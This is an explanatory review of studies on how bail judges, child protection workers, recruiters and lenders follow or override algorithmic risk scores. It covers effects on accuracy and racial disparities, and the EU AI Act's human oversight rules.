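A comparison of judges with an algorithm can give almost any result, depending on what is assumed about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges with the algorithm that advised them. They found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if no detained defendant would have committed misconduct (missing a court date or being rearrested), and that none did worse if every detained defendant would have.

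Their solution uses the court's rota. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on duty, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show how often defendants in general commit misconduct. No judge does this, but release rates range from just over 70% to more than 95%. The researchers can therefore plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a straight line and extend it to 100% release. For example, if the misconduct rate averages 13% for judges who release 80% of defendants and 14% for judges who release 90%, the line reaches 15% at full release.

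Repeating this for defendants at or below each risk score gives the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had by releasing everyone up to that score. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judges, but the main result depends little on this assumption. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants, between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

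### How often the judges overrode the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6, separately for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people with the highest score for the risk of a new arrest.

| Recommendation | Cases | Judge's decision agreed | Override |
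|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 28,208 (88%) | 3,784 detained (12%) |
| Detain | 5,863 | 2,721 (46%) | 3,142 released (54%) |

Judges overrode 18% of recommendations. Not all of these overrides were deliberate, because the researchers count defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail that the judge set. Of the people released against the algorithm's advice, 82% got out by paying bail. Whether a bail order counts as an override could therefore depend on whether the defendant can afford to pay.

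### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A judge may override an algorithm because they are more lenient overall or because they disagree with it about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also compare the judge with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants. The lottery randomises the release decision itself, not whether to accept the algorithm's recommendation.

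The next table shows the comparison for 100 invented defendants, 15 of whom would commit misconduct if released. The judge, the algorithm and the lottery each release 80.

| | Judge | Algorithm | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, commit misconduct | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Released, behave well | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| Detained, would commit misconduct | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Detained, would behave well | 18 | 16 | 17 |
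| Misconduct rate among those released | 16.3% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% | 71% |

At a fixed release rate, each extra person wrongly released takes the place of someone who would have behaved well, so one bad swap causes two errors. In symbols,

loss of accuracy = 2 × release rate × increase in misconduct rate.

In the table this is 2 × 0.8 × 2.5, or 4 percentage points.

On average, the real judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. At their overall release rate of 83%, that implies accuracy about 4 points lower. After correcting for chance variation between judges, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% did better, and 69% did worse than the lottery. The abstract of the later journal version gives the same 90% and 10% figures and again describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

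The comparison with the algorithm is much more reliable than the one with the lottery. In other versions of the analysis, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 74% to 98%. The share who did worse than the lottery was 92% with a more flexible line, 41% without an adjustment for the time of the shift, and only 20% when misconduct meant missing court. The lottery estimates vary so much because the lottery does only slightly worse than the algorithm. If the 84.5% of defendants the algorithm rated safest were released, 13.8% would commit misconduct, compared with 14.7% under a lottery. A small error in either figure can change whether many judges appear to do better or worse than the lottery.

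Oddly, the estimates also imply that the people whom judges detained would have committed misconduct less often than the people they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants, so the rate among detained defendants would have been only about 9%. Money bail could explain part of this, since it detains people who are poor and not necessarily dangerous. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so chance could also explain the difference.

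Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among those released. But the number of people who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 arrested, because more people would be free to do so.

### What separates the better judges

To study the reasons for these differences, the researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group includes any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so it is larger than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and some of its members probably did worse. As a group, though, they had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. The differences also persisted. When a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher relative to the algorithm's,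 the judge's relative rate in the second half was 0.69 points higher on average.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts that it used, such as criminal history. They differed more in how they used other information:

- **Contact details.** With other facts held equal, an out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9 points in the weaker group and 3 points in the stronger one. Such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.
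- **Warnings from court staff.** Pretrial officers could note an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim. These factors did predict misconduct, but weaker judges were slightly more likely to release people who had them.
- **Conditions of release.** Weaker judges set money bail 10 points more often at the same risk score. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
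- **Recent shocks.** After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' rates hardly changed.

The last difference is just short of statistical significance. Across all judges, the reaction mainly affected non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for white defendants. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker group gave more weight to race when deciding on money bail, while the stronger group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

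These patterns leave most of the difference unexplained. When the researchers predicted the weaker judges' decisions from everything they had coded from the case reports, the predictions accounted for only 1 of the 3.5 points by which these judges trailed the algorithm. Much of the rest may come from individual judges treating similar cases differently.

The study measures fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who would behave the same way if released, so its result summarises gaps in error rates, not the gap in selection rates. About two thirds of judges had a larger racial disparity than the algorithm, and one third had a smaller one. Judges with smaller disparities were more likely to be in the stronger group. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were generally fairer too, although they reduced the disparity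 without eliminating it.

A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would have difficulty choosing them, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably and their backgrounds are little help. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but with 62 judges and many characteristics to test, that could be due to chance.

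### Kentucky: a new recommendation with the same scores

The judges in that city received a risk score and a recommendation together, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates them using a change in Kentucky law. Court staff already calculated a score from 0 to 24 for each defendant and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

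Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a starting rate of 31%. This is a large effect for a recommendation that contained no new prediction. Judges still set money bail in roughly half the cases where the state advised against it.

The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so the level itself could explain part of the increase. To separate the two effects, Albright's April 2025 version of the study compares defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate risk (a score of 13) and high risk (14). Before the law, defendants just below the boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterwards they were 12.7 points more likely, a rise of 6.2 points. Albright estimates that judges had used the risk level in about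 80% of cases before the law, so the 6.5 points could understate the full effect of the "moderate" label by up to 6.5 / 0.8 − 6.5 = 1.6 points. The recommendation alone then accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among people just above the boundary.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the state's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit the explanation that judges felt obliged to do what the legislature had asked.

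### How uneven adherence widened the racial gap

In the 2024 version, lenient recommendations raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white defendants in the sample were about 1.4 points more likely to receive lenient bail. If judges had accepted every recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. Selective compliance can push the gap above both figures, which random acceptance at one rate for everyone would have prevented.

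This fairness result compares the selection rates of Black and white defendants who have the same risk score, without matching them on later behaviour.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, whatever the defendant's race. Each 10-point increase in that share was associated with a response about 4 points smaller.

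A gap can open in this way even if every judge treats both races equally. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, another has 100 of each, and all judges initially give lenient bail to 30% of people. After the law, judges in the first county raise this to 50% for both races, while judges in the second change nothing. Statewide, 48% of white defendants now get lenient bail, compared with 40% of Black defendants. An audit of individual judges would find no gap. Ge and colleagues prove a guarantee that no judge's own gap will grow, but such a guarantee would not prevent this statewide gap.

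The April 2025 version drops the racial analysis from its abstract and introduction and has no section about it. It also uses about 131,000 cases instead of 142,000 and lowers the main estimate for people near the boundary from 50% to between 30% and 40%. The omission doesn't mean the racial estimates were withdrawn, but they come from the earlier version. They are also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15 points for the 8-point difference between the effects for white and Black defendants.

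*What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) briefly reports that New York City judges did not follow the city's assessment consistently across racial groups. From 2021 to 2023, the assessment recommended release without bail for 88% of people, at similar rates across those groups.

### The Dane County trial

The most direct way to measure the effect of recommendations is to show them in some cases and withhold them in others. Researchers at Harvard Law School and the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They randomized whether the official at a defendant's first hearing saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score based on age and criminal history. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying.

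In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the PSA advised cash bail | 43% | 52% |
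| Cash bail when the PSA advised a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The 70% is agreement by coincidence, since those judges saw no recommendation. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If seeing it never made a judge switch from agreeing to disagreeing, judges accepted about 19% of the recommendations they would otherwise have disagreed with, close to the 23% among the lay participants who judged COMPAS cases. Some decisions changed to cash bail and others changed away from it, so its overall use stayed almost the same.

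Randomisation also solves part of the problem of missing outcomes. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond, so the number of unnecessary cash bail orders is unknown. But the two halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would behave well with a signature bond. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 62 receive a signature bond and behave well when the recommendation is hidden, but only 60 do so when it is shown. Showing the recommendation must then have led to 2 more unnecessary cash bail orders per 100 people. The trial can therefore measure the change in the number of wrong decisions, but not their total.

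That change was not statistically significant for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences, either overall or among white defendants, non-white defendants, men or women. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fairness result concerns changes in errors within each group, so it does not show that the groups had equal error rates to begin with.

They also calculated limits on how the PSA would have performed if it had decided alone. It would have ordered more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, especially for non-white defendants. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts, although this is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. A learned rule for when to show the PSA's advice limited it to people with several high scores and lowered the error rate for new offences by only about 1 point.

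### What a trial of this size could detect

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, and the estimates do rule out very large effects. But a rough calculation from the published proportions gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the change in the share of wrong decisions. The change would therefore have to be at least about 8 or 9 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

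The recommendations could hardly have had so large an effect. If they changed 5.6% of decisions and every change corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points. If 60% of the changes corrected a mistake and 40% introduced one, it would have fallen by about 1 point, a drop that would take tens of thousands of cases in each half of the trial to detect. The result is therefore good evidence that the PSA did not greatly change decisions in Dane County, but weak evidence that it had no effect on accuracy.

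The test for racial differences is even weaker. When a sample contains two groups of equal size, the standard error of the change in the gap between them is twice that of the overall change, which makes it 6 or 7 points here. Gaps in bail decisions are easier to measure because no decisions are missing, but even there, a change of 8 points like the one in Kentucky would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance.

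*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the full trial, whose roughly 4,700 cases reduce the standard errors by more than a third. Among people with the second-highest score for new offences, officials granted signature bonds in 45% of cases when they saw the recommendation and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of all defendants committed a new offence in the first half of the trial and 27% in the second. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

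Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not distinguish well between risky and safe defendants in Dane County, and bail seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even excellent recommendations could not have prevented much crime.

This second reason also affects what counts as a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as wrong whenever the defendant later offends, even if cash bail would not have prevented the offence. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues (2023) separate people whose misconduct a stricter decision would have prevented from those who would have offended anyway. This distinction is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

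### Why the findings are compatible

The city study and the Dane County trial seem to conflict on whether judges are better than algorithms. In the city, most judges did worse than the algorithm, while in Dane County the algorithm alone would have made more unnecessary bail orders than the judges did. This is mainly because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed in the city study, while Ben-Michael and colleagues did not in the Dane County trial.

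Suppose 5 of 100 defendants would commit a violent offence. A judge orders cash bail for 25 people, including 2 of the 5, and so makes 26 mistakes: 23 unnecessary orders and 3 missed offenders. An algorithm that ranks defendants better might also recommend cash bail for 25 people but include 3 of the 5, making 24 mistakes. If its designers set a stricter cut-off, so that it recommends cash bail for 36 people, including 4 of the 5, it makes 33 mistakes. It is then worse than the judge at deciding whom to release, even though it ranks risk better. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while judges who did not see it ordered cash bail for 25%.

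The city study also has no cases without recommendations. It shows that most judges would have done better if they had followed the algorithm more closely, but they may still have done better with it than without it. The trial compares decisions made with and without recommendations, but for a different tool in a different court.

The larger effect on decisions in Kentucky is also unsurprising. The state's recommendations all favoured leniency and covered 90% of defendants, and judges had been lenient with fewer than a third of those defendants. In Dane County, judges already agreed with 70% of the recommendations, and the rest were sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient than the judges' own decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic advice has not yet changed judges' bail or sentencing decisions much, so Kentucky may be unusual.

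The racial results differ partly because of geography. Kentucky's racial gap came mostly from judges in different places responding differently to the same policy. A trial within a single county can't detect that kind of gap, however many cases it includes.

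## Child protection workers who depart from a risk score

US child protection agencies receive about four million reports of alleged child abuse or neglect a year. Workers often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Some agencies now give them a risk score based mostly on the family's past records. The score largely leaves out the new allegation, which the workers also have. This gives them more reason to depart from an algorithm than bail judges have, since judges and their algorithms use much the same facts.

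### When selection is a burden

To "screen in" a report means to investigate it. An investigation can be intrusive and frightening, and it can lead to compulsory services or the child's removal to foster care, so being selected is a burden, unlike being approved for a loan. In this section, the selection-rate gap is the screen-in rate for Black children minus the rate for white children. A positive gap means that the agency investigates a larger share of the reports about Black children.

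Not being selected can also harm a child in danger, who may get no help. Suppose that 30 of 100 children in one group are in danger, and 20 of 100 in another. An agency that investigated exactly those children would make no errors, but the groups' investigation rates would differ by 10 percentage points. If it closed that gap by not investigating 10 of the 30, it would leave those 10 children in danger. A smaller gap can result from fewer needless investigations of Black families, more missed abuse, or more investigations of white families.

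In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, differences in need seem to explain only part of the racial gap in screening decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that before the county introduced a risk score, workers screened in reports about Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The gap was 6 points among reports that would have had the same score, and 9 to 10 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment.

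### Allegheny County's workers and its algorithm

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw the higher of the two scores for the highest-scoring child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more made investigation the default, but supervisors could override this and did so for 21% of the children concerned.

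Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with simulated decisions by the tool alone, which the county has never allowed. The simulation screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range that the tool labels high-risk, and no one else. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

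The algorithm alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The table divides the children by who would have investigated them.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Both algorithm and workers | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Algorithm only | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Workers only | 13.1% | 19.5% |
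| Neither | 15.9% | 29.6% |

More than half of the narrowing in the racial gap in investigation rates came from extra investigations of white children. The share of children whom workers spared an investigation that the algorithm alone would have triggered was 4.7 percentage points higher among Black children than among white children. The share whom workers investigated when the algorithm alone would not have triggered an investigation was 6.4 points higher among white children than among Black children.

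The workers were not more lenient towards Black children with the same simulated label. Where the algorithm would have investigated, they declined for 31% of Black children and 35% of white children. Where it would not, they investigated 45% and 40%. The gap narrowed because workers departed from so many labels of both kinds, and the labels differed so much by race. If they had departed from each label equally often for both races, they would have screened in about 67% of the children the algorithm selected and 42% of the others, giving a gap of

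(0.67 − 0.42) × 20 = 5 points.

The actual gap was 9 points, but the workers' greater strictness with Black children may reflect differences within these broad labels. For example, 37% of Black children and 22% of white children had scores that made investigation the default. A narrower gap than the algorithm's is also weak evidence of good judgement, since under the formula, deciding by coin flip would have reduced the gap to zero.

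### What the workers said they did

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most said they weighed the score against everything else in the report. One caseworker wanted to investigate a family with a middling score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and serious dental problems. Another wanted to screen out a family with the maximum score because the child was already in custody.

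Nine of the 13 workers thought that the tool overrated the risk for families with long records of contact with public services and underrated it for those without. GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to the present. Because Black families in the county have more of these records on average, discounting them can narrow the racial gap even if the worker does not consider race. Five caseworkers did consider race, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One said that many reports about Black families were "bogus".

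These accounts are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers the racial gaps before asking about them, which may have influenced the explanations.

### Corrected data and a reversed result on accuracy

Just before the study was published, the county told the researchers that its own analysis used different records and exclusions. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the county's data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

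| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Gap under the algorithm alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Gap under workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main racial finding held after the correction, but the algorithm's screen-in rate was no longer close to the workers'. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 15 partly because it made the two rates similar. In the corrected data, the algorithm would screen in 59% of Black and white children, compared with the workers' 47%. A fairer comparison would hold the rate constant, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges. The algorithm would also screen in 47% if it selected every child with a default investigation and a random 61% of the other high-risk children.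 Its racial gap would then be about 15.5 points, still more than twice the workers'.

Correcting the data reversed the accuracy result. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the algorithm was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data don't show whether the algorithm or the workers were more accurate.

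Both figures are close to the 50% expected from flipping a fair coin. Accuracy is necessarily low when an agency investigates many more children than meet the definition, so these figures don't show that the score is useless. If 20 of 100 children meet the definition, an algorithm that selects 59 for investigation must be wrong about at least 39, and workers who investigate 47 must be wrong about at least 27. The workers' slightly higher accuracy in the corrected data could therefore come from investigating fewer children.

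The measure is also a poor guide to whether a child needed help. It counts an investigation as a mistake if it leads to support that keeps the family together. A child can be placed in foster care only if the agency gets involved, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it. Workers objected that repeat reports can come from divorced parents retaliating against each other, and said they were judging immediate safety instead of predicting events two years ahead.

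### When the displayed score was wrong

A technical fault made the Allegheny tool show wrong scores for some reports during its first year and a half. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) to test whether workers could tell bad scores from good ones. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. Workers' decisions had also moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

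To be more accurate than the tool, workers have to override its errors at a higher rate than its correct recommendations, but that alone is not enough. If the tool were right 80% of the time, they would have to override its errors at more than four times the rate of its correct recommendations.

"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, so the study is good evidence that workers notice when a score doesn't fit a family but weaker evidence that their overrides protect more children. Workers may have noticed these mismatches because they could look up many of the records that the score summarised.

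Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to simulate the algorithm. Because of the fault, some apparent departures before December 2017 were therefore from scores that the workers never saw. The comparison shows how the workers' decisions differed from those of a working algorithm, which is not quite the same as how they responded to its advice.

### A randomised experiment in Colorado

The Allegheny studies could not randomise who saw a score. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomised this in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. For a randomly chosen half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. For the other households, the teams saw no score, even if someone reported the family again.

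The model did not use race or the current allegation. The teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The final sample had 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which neither the workers nor the model had. Their index combines six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergency visits. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to 0.13, although this fall was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, though several other methods gave similar results.

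The teams achieved this while still choosing to investigate about 30% of children, and without investigating high-scoring children more often. They chose different children. When the score was available, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams also wrote about custody, siblings and changes over time more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what the new allegation added to it.

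In this experiment, the score improved decisions without making workers follow it more closely, so agreement with the score would have been a misleading measure of its usefulness.

### The racial gap among low-scoring children

Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, most of whom were white. The next table gives the gaps implied by the study's regression estimates.

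| | Gap without the score | Gap with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Children with below-median scores | 43 points | 2 points |
| Children with above-median scores | 11 points | 11 points |
| All children | 20 points | 7 points |

The improvement occurred entirely among low-scoring children. Teams may have taken a low score as reassurance that a Black child's family history was no more worrying than that of other low-scoring children, whom they investigated less than a third of the time. Grimon and Mills found no sign of increased harm among low-scoring Black children, but the group was too small to rule it out.

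The sample included only 170 Black children, and when they are divided by score and access to the tool, the smallest of the four groups has 23. Siblings share a decision, and reports in the sample covered an average of 1.65 children, so those 23 children represent about 14 decisions. The 95% interval for the 40-point reduction among low-scoring children runs from about 5 to 75 points. When the researchers also used hospital records to identify Black children, the estimate fell to 22 points and was no longer statistically significant. Their pre-registered test, which used the full range of scores instead of dividing them at the median, was not significant either.

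The overall reduction of 13 points was not statistically significant. With a standard error of 11 points, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true change only if it were about 30 points, which is more than the original gap. The result is encouraging evidence about low-scoring children, but it cannot establish that the tool reduced racial disparity overall.

The evidence on racial differences in harm is even weaker. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant joint reduction in disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a software problem, and the corrected test is not significant.

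### Workers alone or the algorithm alone as the baseline

Cheng and colleagues found that workers in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap by departing from the score, compared with an algorithm deciding alone. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills mainly compared workers who had a score with workers who had none, and found that seeing a score narrowed the gap. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different baselines.

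| | Workers alone | Algorithm alone | Workers with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, corrected data | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Colorado | 20 points | More than 7 points | 7 points |

The same Allegheny decisions narrowed the gap by 11 points against one baseline and by less than 1 point against the other. The first figure is relevant to a county considering full automation, but a county deciding whether to buy the tool needs the second, which gives little reason to expect the gap to change much.

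In Colorado, Grimon and Mills also simulated an algorithm that selected the highest-scoring 30% of children for investigation. Its racial gap was larger than that of workers who had the score, though the estimate is imprecise. It would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without a score did. The Colorado results therefore agree with those of Cheng and colleagues when the baseline is the same.

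Departing from a model, like accepting its suggestions at random, tends to narrow the gap between groups when the model's gap is larger than the one people would produce alone, as in Allegheny County. Uneven departures can still widen the gap, as they did among Kentucky's bail judges.

How workers would decide without the tool is harder to measure in Allegheny County because every worker got it at once. Cheng and colleagues warn that changes in the law or in the kinds of reports could also have affected the racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues address this by using data from 2010 to 2020 and checking that screen-in rates for the two races had followed similar trends before the tool was introduced. They estimate that the tool reduced the 11-point screening gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. False positives and false negatives,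 defined by later removals, fell for both races. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, but their before-and-after comparison is better suited to measuring its effect than a simulation of the algorithm alone.

The improvement in screening was concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation was usually the default. The default may have helped by leaving workers less room to treat Black and white families with similar scores differently. Colorado had no such rule, and whether it needed one also depends on whether workers could see the score. Among children with the maximum score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score and only 0.1 above when they could, although this difference is uncertain (p = 0.07). Mandatory investigation of these children would have caught many whom workers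 missed when they lacked the score, but far fewer when they had it.

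## Recruiters and lenders who oversee a fair or a biased model

Recruiters and loan officers often have less to add to a model's advice than child protection workers do, because the model may use the same application form they read. But European law will rely on them to catch discrimination by the model.

### What European law expects of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI for recruitment and credit assessment as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the overseer must be able to understand the system's output and be free not to use it. The Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without questioning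 it.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. In the meantime, people can still invoke the EU's data protection law, which gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

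Article 14 is mainly about what an overseer is able to do. A guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm and promoting fairness. An overseer who understands a model and is free to reject its advice could meet Article 14's standard without achieving these results.

### The European Commission's experiment

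Gaudeul and colleagues, who work mainly at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested oversight with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. To get applicants, they first asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

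Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and lenders earned more if the borrower repaid more. Because all the applicants had already done the tasks, the researchers also knew how the rejected ones would have performed.

The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a short questionnaire that stood in for an interview. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a discriminatory one. The models graded every applicant from −− to ++, both overall and on each characteristic they used.

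The discriminatory models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair models used neither characteristic. The researchers had first tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once. The models called "fair" could therefore still select groups at different rates.

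The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

### How the professionals chose without a model

Professionals who decided alone slightly preferred women. The regression estimates imply that, when choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike, they chose the woman 54.2% of the time, a selection-rate gap of 8.4 percentage points. The preference appeared among recruiters but not among lenders. Yet 51% of participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants.

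Applicants' nationality mainly affected the choices of German professionals. Two of the published estimates together imply that they chose the Italian applicant about 44% of the time, a gap of roughly 13 points in favour of German applicants. Italian professionals chose Italian and German applicants almost equally often.

### How often they followed the models

Participants followed the fair and biased models equally, though the researchers had expected them to follow the fair one more often. They didn't follow either model much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

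If the recruiters and lenders would have chosen each applicant half the time without advice, 55% agreement means that they accepted about 10% of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. The lay participants who judged COMPAS cases accepted 23% of such recommendations. The figure for the professionals could be lower than 10%, because both they and the models favoured applicants with high incomes and good interview scores, so they would have agreed fairly often without advice.

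The next table compares the applicants whom participants chose with those whom the models recommended.

| | Sums solved by the person hired | Sums if the recruiter had followed the model | Points repaid by the borrower | Points if the lender had followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Discriminatory model | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

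Participants did no better with a model than without one, and no better than if they had chosen at random. Leaving out gender and nationality made the recommendations less accurate, but recruiters hired equally productive people with either model because they followed so little of the advice. The models' advantage may also be overstated, since the applicants came from the same 528 people whose results were used to train the models.

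### What equal acceptance implies

If people accept the same share q of contrary advice from either model, the mixing formula gives

final gap with the biased model − final gap with the fair model = q × difference between the models' gaps.

The people in charge therefore pass on the same fraction of whatever bias the model has. They don't filter out the bad advice.

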